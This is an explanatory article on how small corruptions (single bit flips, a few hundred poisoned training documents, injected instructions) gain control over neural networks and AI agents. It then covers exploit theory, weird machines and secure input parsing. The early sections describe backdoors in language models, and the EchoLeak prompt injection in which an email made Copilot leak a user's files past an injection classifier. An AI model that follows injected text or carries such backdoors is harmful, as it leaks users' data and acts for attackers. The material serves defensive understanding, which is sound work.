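# How small corruptions gain control of neural networks and AI agents

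## What counts as a small corruption, and what counts as control?

A small corruption is a change to a tiny part of the data that a computer system relies on, such as a single bit in memory or one file among millions. Most such changes do nothing, but a few give an attacker power far out of proportion to their size. Security researchers have studied these for decades, and there are now cases in AI systems. Li, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection*, planted hidden behaviour in image-recognition models by flipping one bit. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, made language models produce gibberish whenever a chosen phrase appears by adding 250 documents to their training data. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, describe how one email could make Microsoft's office assistant Copilot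 leak its user's confidential files once it had read the email. Microsoft fixed the flaw in May 2025 and reported no sign that anyone had used it.

The attackers in these cases wrote to different parts of the system and needed very different kinds of access. What they gained ranged from a broken model to a stolen file.

### What there is to corrupt

Most current AI models are neural networks, which pass data through layers of simple units called neurons. Each connection between two neurons has a strength called a weight, which is a number, and the weights determine what the network computes. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that during training, an algorithm shows the model examples and automatically adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. Training a leading model takes billions or trillions of examples and runs for weeks or months.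 The resulting weights are stored in a very large file. To use the model, a computer loads the file into memory and does arithmetic with the weights on every new input. In an ordinary program, a programmer can point to the line of code that checks a password, but a neural network has no such line because its weights determine what it does.

The examples make up the training data, or training corpus. Developers of language models gather much of this data from the public web, and it is too large for anyone to read in full.

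A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It takes a sequence of tokens, predicts which token is likely to come next, adds it to the end, and repeats. The sequence it can take in at once is its context window. The developer's instructions, the user's request, the conversation so far and any documents fetched by the surrounding software all go into that window as one sequence. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, stresses that the model does not inherently distinguish between instructions and data in that sequence. Developers can label a passage as data, but the label is just more tokens, which the model may ignore.

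An agent is a language model that acts over several steps using tools, such as email or a code runner. The model itself only produces output, so ordinary software runs the tools. The model writes a tool call, which is a request in an agreed format that specifies a tool and what to do with it. The software runs the tool and adds the result to the context window, and the model continues from there. An email or web page that the agent opens therefore joins the same sequence as the user's instructions. Agents may also keep a memory from one session to the next, as *Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) describes, so a bad instruction can outlast the conversation in which it arrived.

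### Where an attacker can write

Security researchers distinguish a flaw from what it allows an attacker to do. *Exploit Equivalence Classes*, a post by Ben Hawkes on the Isosceles blog, defines a bug as a gap between what a programmer meant to build and what they built. A primitive is the general ability a bug gives an attacker, such as writing any value to any place in memory. An exploit combines primitives to make the system do something it plainly should not. A write primitive, then, is the smallest change an attacker can make to a system's state, such as flipping one bit or adding one document.

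Attackers rarely stop there. Hawkes describes how they turn a weak primitive into a stronger one. This is generally called escalation, where a small change yields more power over a system than it seems to grant. In the theory worked out for ordinary programs, the attacker finds and programs an unintended computer inside the target. This computer is called a "weird machine", a term that Dartmouth's *What are Weird Machines?* traces to a 2009 talk.

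An attacker can write to three main places in an AI system: memory, the training corpus and the context window. Memory holds the weights while the model runs. An outsider doesn't have permission to change them there, but a hardware fault can alter them. A Rowhammer attack causes such a fault by repeatedly accessing one row of memory, which flips bits in nearby rows. Li and colleagues assume the attacker runs a program on the same machine as the model, which can happen when customers share a server.

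The training corpus is easier to reach, since anyone can publish a web page that a developer may collect. Souly and colleagues also consider fine-tuning data, the smaller sets of examples that developers use later to shape a model's behavior. These often come from outside contractors, and an attacker might become one, though researchers have studied that route much less.

An attacker can write to the context window without any special access. The EchoLeak attacker, who could not log in to Copilot or ask it questions, only had to email the victim, because Copilot answers questions by searching the user's mail and files and adding what it finds to the prompt. Untrusted content is anything an agent reads that an outsider could have written. Prompt injection is text in untrusted content that the system follows as if its user or operator had written it.

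Many attacks on weights and training data aim to plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. The attacker therefore needs a second write, because someone has to put the trigger in the input. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that a backdoor planted through training data requires control over both that data and the input at the time of use. The bit that Li and colleagues flip also depends on a trigger, and changes very little until an image containing it arrives.

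| Corruption | What the attacker writes | Where | Access required | When the effect appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped weight bits | One or a few bits of the weights | Memory of the machine that runs the model | A program on the same machine, and usually a copy of the weights | Once the bit flips; for a backdoor, when an input contains the trigger |
| Poisoned training documents | A few hundred documents | Training corpus | A way to get text into the corpus, such as a public web page | After training, perhaps months later; for a backdoor, when an input contains the trigger |
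| Injected instruction | A sentence or a few paragraphs | Context window | A way to put text where the agent will read it | When the agent reads it, or in a later session if it enters the agent's memory |

### Damage, targeted control and open-ended control

An attacker can gain three levels of influence over a system. The weakest is damage, where the system works worse but the attacker does not choose what it does. With targeted control, the attacker chooses one behaviour in advance, usually tied to a trigger. With open-ended control, the attacker can keep giving the system new instructions, and it carries them out.

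For attacks on weights, the line between damage and targeted control has a mathematical form. Almalky, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Hands*, write s for an input, Ŵ for the weights after the flips and F(s, Ŵ) for the model's output. L is the loss, a number that grows as the output moves away from a given answer, and E is the average over inputs. In what they call an untargeted attack, the attacker looks for the flips that

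maximise E[ L( F(s, Ŵ), c ) ]

where c is the correct answer. This pushes the model away from the truth, no matter where it lands. In a targeted attack, the attacker looks for the flips that

minimise E[ L( F(s, Ŵ), t ) ]

where t is an answer the attacker has picked. On paper the two look like near twins. But there are countless ways to be wrong and only one way to be t, so damage should usually be the easier goal. Almalky and colleagues give no formula for open-ended control, and it could hardly take this shape, because the attacker has not yet settled on any t when making the change.

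The grades rank the attacker's power over the system, not the harm done. A model that outputs gibberish to everyone is broken, but nobody has taken it over. Breaking it may still be what the attacker wanted. NIST lists loss of availability, meaning that users can no longer get timely and reliable service, as a separate attacker goal alongside violations of integrity and privacy. A hospital might be worse off with a model that fails in the middle of a shift than with one that has a planted behavior nobody ever triggers.

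Evidence that one flipped bit can wreck a model does not show that one flipped bit can steer it. *TFL* (2026), a study of bit flips in language models, describes a method that steers models to false answers specified by the attacker. Earlier methods either missed the chosen answer or badly degraded the whole model. In *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability*, Thomas Dullien (2017) argues that not every malfunction in ordinary software has security implications, and that to tell which ones do, one must first state what the system was supposed to guarantee.

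Serious damage is also easier to detect than a backdoor. It shows up in routine quality tests, but a backdoored model can pass them because they are unlikely to contain the trigger.

Real cases can fall between grades. Souly and colleagues built a backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They chose both the phrase and its effect in advance, so the backdoor meets the definition of targeted control, but an attacker can only use it to make the model break down on cue. They call this a denial-of-service attack. They also tested a backdoor that switches the model from English to German, because that shifts the output in a chosen direction instead of only breaking it.

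EchoLeak is hard to classify for the opposite reason. One email gave the system one task, which is targeted control. But until Microsoft fixed the flaw, an attacker could have sent another email with a different task, written in ordinary language, without finding a new flaw. How much an attacker can control depends on the system's tools. David C puts the impact of an injection at the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to every tool the system can call. For a well-equipped agent, that is close to open-ended control. An image classifier with one planted wrong label gives the attacker no such way to send new tasks.

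### Small by which measure?

Counting flipped bits seems the cleanest way to measure a corruption's size, though one flip can change a weight slightly or enormously, depending on the bit. A language model with 8 billion weights, at 8 bits each, holds 64 billion bits, so one flip is tiny by that count. But in an example from Li and colleagues, flipping one bit of the number 0.75, stored in the 32-bit format that full-precision models use, can turn it into −0.75, 0.875, 1.5 or roughly 2.5 × 10³⁸.

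Earlier studies of poisoning measured it as a share of the training data and assumed an attacker who controls a fixed percentage, such as 0.1%. Souly and colleagues trained their largest model on 260 billion tokens, and 0.1% of that is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents at the average length of their poisoned ones. Their 250 poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of that corpus. The same 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's corpus, a share about twenty times larger, although the attacker's work was the same. The documents total 420,000 tokens, about as many as three or four novels, so they are small only relative to the corpus.

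An injected instruction is short, but it can make up quite a large share of what the model is reading at that moment, far larger than any poisoned document's share of a corpus. Its length is also a poor measure of the work behind it. The EchoLeak email had to get past several of Microsoft's safeguards, including a classifier built to catch injections, and researchers at the firm Aim Security had to work out how to do that before they could report the flaw.

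That work is part of preparation, which covers the knowledge and access an attacker needs to choose and deliver a change. NIST classifies attacks by how much the attacker knows about the system. A white-box attacker knows everything about it, while a black-box attacker knows little or nothing and may only be able to send queries. A gray-box attacker knows something in between, such as the model's architecture but not its weights.

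Bit flips are small changes, but they depend on preparation more than other corruptions do. Almalky and colleagues report that a random flip generally leaves a language model's performance intact, so an attacker has to choose which bit to flip. Specifying one bit among 64 billion takes about 36 bits of information, and working out which one to specify takes much more. Li and colleagues assume a white-box attacker who has the weights, the architecture and a small set of clean inputs, and already has a program running on the right machine. Almalky and colleagues assume less, since their attacker knows the architecture but studies a public model of the same design.

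Someone who poisons a web corpus cannot know the model's weights, because they do not exist yet when the documents go online. An attacker who emails an agent's user needs the user's address and a fair idea of what the agent's filters let through.

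## How can one flipped bit defeat an ordinary program?

On its own, a flipped bit only leaves a wrong number in memory. To benefit from it, an attacker who knows which bit to flip still needs the program to keep running on that number and do work its author never planned. Dullien, who was on Google's security research team Project Zero when he published his paper, set out a theory of how this happens and tried it out on two versions of a toy server he wrote. A single flipped bit gives the attacker someone else's secret in one version and practically nothing in the other.

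### The intended machine

To tell whether a program has a flaw, we first have to say what a flawless version would do. Dullien describes the flawless version as a finite-state machine, which is a set of states plus rules that determine the next state and the output from the current state and input. Real computers have finite memory, so in principle a finite-state machine can describe any real program, though the number of states may be enormous and programmers almost never write them down. Formally, the machine is written as (Q, i, F, Σ, Δ, δ, σ), where Q is the set of states, i is the starting state, F is the set of final states, and Σ and Δ are the sets of possible inputs and outputs. Given a state and an input, the function δ gives the next state and σ gives the output.

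This is the intended machine. The programmer has only a general-purpose computer, and so writes a program, which Dullien calls an emulator, to make the computer act like the intended machine. *Introduction* (Xu, 2022), a set of lecture slides on Dullien's paper, lists in order several points where the emulation can break. The developer may write code that doesn't match the specification, the compiler may translate correct code into incorrect machine instructions, and the hardware may run correct instructions wrongly. A flipped bit is usually a hardware fault, so it can affect a program that contains no mistakes.

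Dullien's toy server takes two 32-bit numbers at a time, a password p and a secret s. If p is new, the server stores the pair. If it already holds a pair with that password, it prints the stored secret and deletes that pair. It prints 0 as an error message if either number is zero or if it already holds 5,000 pairs, the maximum. The intended machine has one state for every possible set of stored pairs and starts with the empty set.

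### What the server has to guarantee

The server should never give out a secret to someone who doesn't know or guess the password. To make this exact, Dullien borrows a device from cryptography and turns it into a game:

1. The attacker writes an attack program that sends inputs to the server and reads its outputs. (Strictly, the attacker chooses a probability distribution over such programs.)
2. The defender picks a password and a secret at random.
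3. The attack program exchanges n₁ messages with the server.
4. The defender stores the password and secret.
5. The attack program exchanges another n₂ messages with the server.

The attacker wins if the defender's secret appears anywhere in the server's output. The server is secure if, for every attack program,

P(the secret appears) ≤ (n₁ + n₂) / 2³²

There are 2³² possible 32-bit numbers, or about 4.3 billion, so under this bound no attack does better than guessing passwords one after another. Ten thousand attempts would succeed about once in 430,000 games. The attacker must commit to a program before the defender picks anything, which rules out programs that happen to have the right password built in.

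Dullien then lets the attacker pause the server at any moment during step 5, flip one bit of their choice in memory, and let the server continue. The attacker can't touch the first seven memory cells, which stand for the processor's registers, the small stores it calculates with. They also can't change the server's code, because the toy computer keeps code apart from data. This attacker is still much stronger than most real ones, who can rarely stop a program exactly where they like. Dullien chose an unrealistically strong attacker because a program that withstands one also withstands weaker ones.

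### Sane, transitory and weird states

The toy computer has 65,536 memory cells of 32 bits each, or 2,097,152 bits in all, so its memory can hold 2^2,097,152 different contents. Only some of these are meaningful for the server. Dullien sorts the computer's states into three kinds.

A sane state represents a state of the intended machine. Many sane states can represent the same intended one, because a set of pairs has no order but the computer has to put the pairs somewhere. A transitory state occurs partway through an intended step, for example when the server has written a new password to memory but not yet the secret that goes with it. To count as transitory, a state must lead to the intended next state whatever input arrives, and before the server prints anything. Every other state is weird. In Dullien's notation, the three sets don't overlap and together make up everything the computer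 can be in:

Q(cpu) = Q(sane) ∪ Q(transitory) ∪ Q(weird)

Two mappings underlie this split. The first maps each intended state to the set of computer states that can represent it. The second maps a computer state back to the intended state it represents, and is undefined for computer states that represent nothing.

According to Dullien, programming mistakes are probably the most common cause of weird states, but hardware faults such as Rowhammer can also cause them, as can errors in a copy of the program stored on a damaged disk. Reaching a weird state doesn't by itself break any guarantee. The program may crash or return to a sane state without harm.

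### Why input acts as a program

Programs don't usually check whether they are in a weird state, so they keep running. The server still looks for a matching password, prints the number next to it and marks the space as free, but nobody designed those steps for what the memory now contains. They usually leave the server in another weird state, and the next input triggers another step from there.

Dullien points out that an attacker who controls only the input can treat it as a program, and treat the server's code and memory as the machine that runs it. Each input determines which part of the code runs next, much as an instruction determines what a processor does next. This view is mathematically equivalent to the programmer's usual one, in which the code is the program and the input is data. The difference hardly matters while the server stays in sane states, since any sequence of inputs leads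 only to states that the designer allowed. Once the server enters a weird state, the attacker's inputs can take it to states that nobody planned.

The resulting computer is called a weird machine. Its states are the weird states, its instructions are the server's ordinary operations, and the attacker chooses which one runs by sending inputs. The machine halts if the server returns to a sane or transitory state. It is hard to program because the attacker has to work out from the server's code what each instruction does to corrupted memory, and can't easily tell how many states are reachable.

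An exploit is then a program for the weird machine that breaks one of the intended machine's guarantees. Dullien divides the attacker's work into setup (steering the server into a suitable sane state), instantiation (entering the weird state), and programming the weird machine. The weird machine doesn't have to be powerful. In *Understanding the fundamentals of attacks*, slides for an earlier talk, Dullien (2016) argues that the right test is whether the attacker can break a guarantee. Academic papers often demonstrate an attack technique's power by proving it Turing-complete, meaning that it can carry out any computation, but Dullien objects that a harmless program can be Turing-complete too.

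### One flip against linked lists

One version of the server stores its pairs in linked lists. Each pair occupies a block of three cells, which hold the password, the secret and the address of the next block. One list connects the blocks in use and another connects the free ones, so the server can find a free block without searching all of memory. But memory now also contains addresses, which the server follows without checking.

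Dullien's diagrams number the cells from 0. The attacker stores three pairs, which fill cells 0 to 8, and the defender's pair goes into cells 9 to 11. The attacker then retrieves two of their pairs and stores two new ones in the freed space. All of this is ordinary use, and the server is still in a sane state. But one of the attacker's blocks now contains the address 6, where another of their blocks begins, right before the defender's.

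The attacker flips the lowest bit of that address, which changes it from 6 to 7. When the server next follows the list, it starts reading one cell too far along and mistakes every field for a different one.

| Cell | What it holds | Role before the flip | Role when the server starts reading at cell 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Attacker's password | Password | None |
| 7 | Attacker's secret | Secret | Password |
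| 8 | Address of another block | Next address | Secret |
| 9 | Defender's password | Password of the next block | Next address |

The attacker now sends their own secret as if it were a password. The server finds a match in cell 7, prints the contents of cell 8 and frees the block. To free a block, it writes the address of the next free block, here 12, into the block's third cell. That is cell 9, which holds the defender's password, so the password becomes 12. The attacker sends 12 as a password and receives the defender's secret.

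The attacker gets the server to replace the defender's password with a number the attacker can predict, without ever learning the password. The attack takes nine messages and works almost every time, even though the bound allows only about a 1 in 477 million chance of success with that many messages. The flip reveals nothing by itself, but the attacker escalates it using the server's own matching, printing and memory-freeing routines.

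### The same flip against a flat array

The other version of the server keeps its pairs in a fixed array of slots, none of which contains an address. To store a pair, it scans from the start for a slot whose password cell contains 0. To retrieve one, it scans for the password, prints the number beside it and sets the password cell to 0.

To prove that a flip doesn't help here, Dullien shows that an attacker without one can achieve the same result with some extra messages. If that attacker can't beat the guessing bound, the flip can't give more of an advantage than those extra messages do. The proof goes through the things one flip can do to a stored pair.

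| Effect of the flip | State it leads to | How an attacker without the flip gets the same result |
|---|---|---|
| A password changes by one bit | Sane | Retrieve the pair and store it again under the changed password |
| A secret changes by one bit | Sane | Retrieve the pair and store it again with the changed secret |
| A password becomes 0, so the slot counts as empty | Sane | Retrieve the pair, which deletes it |
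| A password becomes identical to another stored password | Weird | Keep one of the pairs under a spare password that neither side ever sends, and use that instead |
| A secret becomes 0 | Weird | Send an invalid input, for which the server also prints 0 |

An attacker can imitate the changes that lead to sane states only if they know the password of the affected pair. But the flip doesn't help an attacker who doesn't know it, because changing one bit of the defender's password doesn't reveal the password.

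Neither of the two weird states is useful to an attacker. When two pairs share a password, a request for that password removes one copy and returns the server to a sane state, while any other input leaves the duplicate in place. Dullien's 2016 slides also cover flips in empty slots. Setting a bit in an empty password cell creates a pair whose secret is 0, which the server prints on request before returning to a sane state. Setting a bit in an empty secret cell has no effect, because the server still treats the slot as empty and overwrites it.

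The extra messages come from the order of the slots. The server always scans from the start, so the imitator may need to put a pair back into exactly the same slot. To do that, they fill up to 4,999 empty slots in front of it with dummy pairs and remove them afterwards. That takes 9,998 messages, which Dullien rounds up to 10,000. An attacker who sends n messages and flips one bit therefore wins with a probability of at most

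(n + 10,000) / 2³²

For an attack of nine messages, that is about 1 in 430,000.

Dullien makes a stronger claim, that the flip gives the attacker less than one bit of advantage, meaning it can't even double their odds. This doesn't follow from his count for attacks shorter than 10,000 messages, since 10,000 extra guesses would far more than double the total for an attacker who otherwise has nine. The difference hardly matters in practice because the odds are tiny either way.

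The assumptions matter more. Dullien assumes that the flat-array server meets the guessing bound when nobody flips a bit. He also leaves readers to check his description of a flip's effects against the 45-line code. The attacker gets only one flip and cannot use it on the registers. The register restriction matters because an attacker who could flip a bit there could ask for their own pair and change the address in the register just before the server reads out the secret, making it print someone else's.

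The guarantee is also limited to secrecy. If a bit flips in the defender's password cell, the defender can no longer retrieve their own secret, but this damage doesn't count as a win for the attacker in this game. "Unexploitable" is therefore meaningful only for a specified attacker and guarantee.

### What makes a program exploitable

Both versions of the server do the same job, so the choice of data structure alone determines whether one flipped bit can expose a secret. Dullien attributes much of the problem to indirection, where one memory cell refers to another. A flip in an address changes which cells the program reads and how it interprets them, while a flip in an ordinary number changes only that number. He suspects that a linked list in memory may be enough to let an attacker do anything, provided they can make the program add and remove items. Avoiding such structures can slow the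 program, since the flat-array server may have to look through 5,000 slots on every request. Dullien leaves open which other data structures could resist corruption and how much slower they would be.

A program that has been proved correct can still be exploitable. Dullien calls a program correct if no path through the software alone leads to a weird state, and non-exploitable if every weird state a given attacker can reach is harmless. A linked-list server could be proved correct and still leak its secrets after a bit flips, because the proof holds only if memory keeps its contents.

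Complexity generally helps the attacker, since each operation a program offers is a possible instruction for its weird machine. Even a small function can be useful. Trail of Bits' *The Good, the Bad, and the Weird* (2018), a post by a security firm, describes one that attaches a new item to a list if nothing follows the current one, and otherwise returns whatever follows. Although the source code treats its inputs as list items, the compiled function accepts any suitable address, so an attacker who has already corrupted a pointer can use it to probe memory elsewhere and then read it or write to it. *Weird Machines in Transport Layer Security* (2026) extends the point to TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic. A protocol that provides memory, arithmetic, conditions and loops gives an attacker the materials for a weird machine, and no single patch removes them.

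### From buffer overflows to weird machines

Exploit writers knew much of this long before anyone formalised it. *Exploit Programming* (Bratus, Locasto and colleagues, 2011) traces the idea back to the buffer overflow, in which a program copies input into a fixed space without checking its length. The excess overwrites nearby memory, including the return address, which determines what code runs when the current function ends. At first, attackers put their own machine code in the input and pointed the return address at it. In 1997 a hacker known as Solar Designer showed that they didn't need to supply any code, because the standard library that the target had already loaded could open a command shell. In 2000 Tim Newsham chained several library calls together, and within months Gerardo Richarte described how to write almost any program this way. Others found useful instructions in ordinary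 bookkeeping code. Given the right corrupted input, a common memory allocator would write four bytes of the attacker's choice to an address of their choice. Bratus and colleagues concluded that an exploit is a constructive proof, because running it shows that the target can perform a computation that people thought impossible.

Credit for these ideas is somewhat unclear. Dullien (2011) named Sergey Bratus as the apparent source of the term "weird machine" but called the underlying ideas folklore that anyone who had built sophisticated exploits already knew in some form. Bratus (2017) estimates that hackers were building exploits out of reusable primitives eight to ten years before academics noticed. *The Weird Machines in Proof-Carrying Code* (Vanegue, 2014) gave an early formal treatment for programs that come with a proof of their own safety, and Dullien says it heavily inspired his model.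 Bratus and colleagues also linked weird machines to the way programs read their input, which became the subject of LangSec.

### Why blocking one technique seldom blocks the goal

The same history explains why defenders have found it so hard to stop exploits permanently. Trail of Bits describes how Microsoft narrowed what an attacker could run. In Windows NT in 1995, the processor could execute any memory it could read, including data. Microsoft made data non-executable in 2004, randomised the location of code in 2006 and by 2016 was restricting where certain jumps in a program could land. Making data non-executable stops attackers who supply their own machine code, but it doesn't stop Solar Designer's technique, which was already seven years old in 2004.

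Restricting jumps wouldn't have protected the linked-list server either, because throughout the attack it runs only its own code, in an order that code allows. Attackers like to hijack a program's flow because they can then program the processor directly instead of using the awkward weird machine, but they often don't have to. Dullien compares a defence against one technique to banning one idiom in a programming language. Programmers can work around the ban unless the idiom is essential. Attackers also need to find a workaround only once per target, and can then keep it in a library and reuse it with the next bug.

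A defence's value therefore depends on whether it makes attackers do extra work once or every time. Trail of Bits is more positive than Dullien about the record so far, and holds that these measures have made successful exploitation much harder. The two positions are compatible, since an obstacle can be hard to get past the first time and easy afterwards. Dullien prefers defences that detect corruption and stop the program quickly, regardless of what the attacker meant to do next. One example is a strong stack cookie, a secret value next to the return address which the program checks before using that address. *How Exploits Impact Computer Science Theory*, a commentary in *Communications of the ACM*, goes further and treats the programmer's original error as only one of many ways to reach the same weird machine, so fixing that error leaves the others available.

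Even a fix in exactly the right place can leave unintended behavior. *Weird Machines as Insecure Compilation* (Paykin, Mertens and colleagues, 2019) describes a program that prints a number, written in a language without negative numbers. The compiled version can handle them, so an attacker can make it print −1, which the original program never could. Adding a check that skips negative numbers prevents this, but the compiled program can then print nothing at all, which the original couldn't do either. Printing 0 in place of a negative number removes the weird machine.

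### Why real software is so hard to clear

One working exploit shows that a program is exploitable, but showing that it isn't requires considering every weird state the attacker can reach and everything that any sequence of inputs could do from there. Dullien needed three theorems and several lemmas to do this for 45 lines of code and a single flipped bit. A web browser has millions of lines, and no one has written down its intended machine. Trail of Bits calls the lack of such a description a basic obstacle, because it is hard to find code that does more than it should without knowing exactly what it should do. In 2018 the firm wrote that tools for finding and classifying weird machines in real software didn't exist yet.

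Experts have a poor record of judging, without proof, whether a corruption can be exploited. Dullien lists three examples: a flaw in the mail server Sendmail, another in the web server Apache, and random bit flips in memory. In each case, much of the security and computer science community was convinced that attackers couldn't do anything meaningful with the corruption, and someone later proved them wrong. His slides quote a typical verdict, that a flaw is "just a single bit error, and hence not exploitable". A single-bit error is exploitable in the linked-list server but not in the flat-array version, and it took a proof to establish that the flat array couldn't be exploited.

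### Problems with the definition

The theory depends on knowing what the programmer intended, and Paykin and colleagues think this is its weak point. An intended machine that exists only in someone's head is underspecified, and programmers rarely think in state machines anyway. They propose to use the programming language itself as the standard. Let V be a program in the original language and V↓ its compiled form. A is whatever the attacker connects to the compiled program, C is any surrounding code written in the original language, and B is the resulting behaviour. Then

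A is an exploit of V if there is no C for which B(C[V]) corresponds to B(A[V↓])

An attack is an exploit if it produces behaviour that no code in the original language could have produced. In database injection, for example, an attacker types a fragment of a query where the program expects a user number and gets back the whole table of users. This is an exploit because the original program could only return one user's entry.

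This definition handles some cases better than Dullien's. A C program may break the formal rules of the language and still do only what a legitimate program could have done. That is an exploit under Dullien's definition but not under Paykin and colleagues'. But their definition also gives odd results. In one of their examples, a slightly overlong input makes a login function print its built-in password in an error message. They concede that this isn't an exploit under their definition, because legitimate code could have printed the same text if its author had happened to type the password in. Running out of memory is an exploit, however, if the original language guarantees unlimited memory.

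Their most useful objection is that Dullien's definition doesn't cover a program that jumps from one sane state to another along a path the intended machine doesn't have. The program never enters a weird state, so by the definition there is no weird machine and no exploit, even though the program has done something it shouldn't. Dullien's proof for the flat array avoids this gap by dealing separately with flips that lead from one sane state to another. But such jumps do occur in real software. *Weird Machines in Transport Layer Security* cites tests in which popular open-source versions of TLS accepted sequences of messages that the protocol never intended, and in several libraries flaws of this kind let attackers bypass authentication. Every state along the way may have been legitimate, in which case a search for corrupted memory would have found nothing wrong.

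## Why does checking input so often fail?

An attacker who can't flip bits in a program's memory can usually still send it input. For decades, security guides have recommended checking every input and rejecting the bad ones, but *Secure Input Handling* (Poll, 2024) attributes most security vulnerabilities to insecure input handling.

Checking input often fails partly because the code has to behave predictably on any sequence of bytes that anyone can send. In *Interview with Sergey Bratus* (Farrow, 2020), Bratus notes that engineers in other fields design for known conditions, such as a maximum wind speed for a bridge. Language-theoretic security, or LangSec, is a method for writing code that behaves predictably on any input. *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory* (Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues, 2011) sets out the theory behind LangSec and identifies kinds of input that no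 program can check reliably.

### Valid inputs as a language

A formal language is a set of strings, and a grammar is a finite list of rules that generates exactly those strings. Sassaman and colleagues treat the valid inputs to a program as a formal language, L. A recogniser is code that decides whether an input belongs to L. A parser also works out the input's structure, such as which bytes are a name and which are a date.

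A correct recogniser accepts only strings in the language L (soundness), accepts all of them (completeness) and always reaches an answer (termination). If it isn't sound, invalid input can reach code written to expect only valid input, and may put the program in a weird state. *Beyond Planted Bugs in "Trusting Trust"* (Bratus, Darley and colleagues, 2014) applies the idea that input acts as a program even to image files. How much a sender can do with such input depends on how complex the language is.

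### The Chomsky hierarchy

In the 1950s the linguist Noam Chomsky ranked grammars by how much they can express. Each rank has a matching type of machine, the weakest that can recognise every language of that rank.

Recognizing a regular language takes only a finite automaton, a machine with a finite number of states that accepts or rejects its input. Lucas, Anantharaman and Smith classify web addresses as a regular language in *Seventy Years of Parsing*. Regular expressions, the search patterns that programmers often use to check input, describe the same class of languages.

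A finite automaton can't check nesting of unlimited depth. Suppose one with 100 states reads 101 opening brackets. It must have been in the same state after two different numbers of brackets, say 40 and 70, so it processes whatever follows in the same way in both cases. If it accepts 40 opening brackets followed by 40 closing ones, it also accepts 70 followed by 40.

Context-free languages allow such nesting. The machine that recognizes them has a stack, a pile of symbols from which it can remove only the top one. It adds a symbol for each opening bracket and removes one for each closing bracket. JSON, a format web services use to exchange data, is context-free because it allows lists inside lists.

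In a context-sensitive language, one part of the input can determine what is valid elsewhere. A common example is a length field, a number that gives the size of the data after it. PNG images and internet packets both have them. In a toy version from Lucas and colleagues, "3aaa" is valid but "2aaa" isn't. The type of machine that recognizes context-sensitive languages can move back and forth over the input, but its memory can only be proportional to the input's length.

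Recognising an unrestricted language takes a Turing machine, a general computer with unlimited memory. A PDF can contain JavaScript programs, and Lucas and colleagues point out that checking the grammar of those programs is manageable. But if a PDF counts as valid only when its programs run without error, recognising a valid PDF takes a Turing machine.

A recogniser that is too weak for its language will wrongly accept or reject some inputs. Several tools for blocking malicious database queries modelled the permitted queries as a regular language, which can't capture arbitrarily deep nesting. The designers of one tool wrote that they didn't find such nesting in practice, but Sassaman and colleagues found four examples of it in the grammar of PostgreSQL, a popular database.

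### What no checker can decide

A problem is undecidable if no program can give the right answer in every case. The best-known example is the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program ever finishes. If a checker could always tell, someone could write a program that runs the checker on its own code, loops forever if the checker predicts that it will finish, and stops if the checker predicts that it won't. The checker would be wrong either way, so no such checker can exist.

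For some unrestricted languages, no algorithm can determine for every input whether it belongs to the language. Suppose the valid inputs are the programs that eventually stop. A recogniser can run each program and accept it when it stops. But a program that is still running after a year might stop later, so the recogniser could be wrong to reject it, and if the program never stops, the recogniser will wait forever.

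Equivalence, or whether two grammars describe the same language, becomes undecidable much lower in the hierarchy, at general context-free languages. The standard proof represents a program's run as a string that lists each step. A context-free grammar can generate exactly the strings that are not correct records of a finished run, because a string needs only one mistake to qualify. A correct record exists only if the program finishes, so the grammar generates every possible string exactly when the program never finishes. Testing whether this grammar is equivalent to one that generates everything would therefore solve the halting problem.

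Testers can still find differences between two context-free grammars by trying one string after another, since it is always possible to determine whether a grammar allows a given string. But even if the first billion strings reveal no difference, a later one may.

Equivalence is decidable for deterministic context-free languages, which a stack machine can recognize without ever having more than one possible next step. Géraud Sénizergues proved this only in 1997.

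| Language class | Example | Is membership decidable? | Is equivalence decidable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | Web addresses | Yes | Yes |
| Deterministic context-free | JSON | Yes | Yes |
| General context-free | Words that read the same backwards | Yes | No |
| Context-sensitive | PNG images | Yes | No |
| Unrestricted | PDFs whose scripts must run without error | No | No |

### The design rules

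The first rule is to use the least powerful language that does the job. If a format doesn't need nesting, its designer should leave it out. Sassaman and colleagues treat computing power as a privilege, like permission to read a file, because an attacker may be able to use whatever power the parser has. *The Seven Turrets of Babel* (Momot, Bratus and colleagues) gives the example of TrueType fonts, which include a full programming language for adjusting the shapes of letters. In 2013 Julia Wolf presented an exploit that used this language to manipulate the operating system's own memory.

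Dejector, a tool from 2005, applies this principle to database queries. It takes the database's grammar and removes every rule that a list of known good queries doesn't need. If an attacker adds a command to a query, the remaining rules can't generate the result, so the parser rejects it. But Dejector works only with the exact version of the database's parser that the grammar came from.

Programs should also recognise the whole input before acting on any of it, a rule known in LangSec as "Full Recognition Before Processing!" Momot and colleagues add that a program should reject invalid input instead of repairing it. This contradicts Postel's law, an old internet principle that tells programmers to "be liberal in what you accept from others". That advice helped different systems work together, but two programs that repair the same broken message in different ways end up with different messages.

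Finally, both ends of a connection need equivalent parsers. Let M be a message, E the sender's encoding and D the receiver's decoding. Sassaman and colleagues require that

D(E(M)) = M

for every M. An attacker looks for a message where this fails and the receiver's misreading leads it to do something useful to the attacker. Momot and colleagues want formats to stay within the deterministic context-free class so that equivalence is at least decidable, although they concede that developers could hardly use Sénizergues's method in practice. They recommend generating parsers automatically from a written grammar.

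### Checks scattered through a program

Many programs have no separate recogniser. Programmers instead mix checks into the code that uses the data and hope that one of them will catch each bad input. Momot and colleagues call this shotgun parsing. By the time a late check fails, the program has acted on the earlier part of the input, and its state is hard to predict.

Sometimes the necessary check is missing, and another component determines what counts as valid. In a 2016 flaw in the web framework Rails, a developer forgot to filter out the dots that let a file path lead to other folders. The operating system then determined which files could be opened, but it had no information about which ones the website was meant to share.

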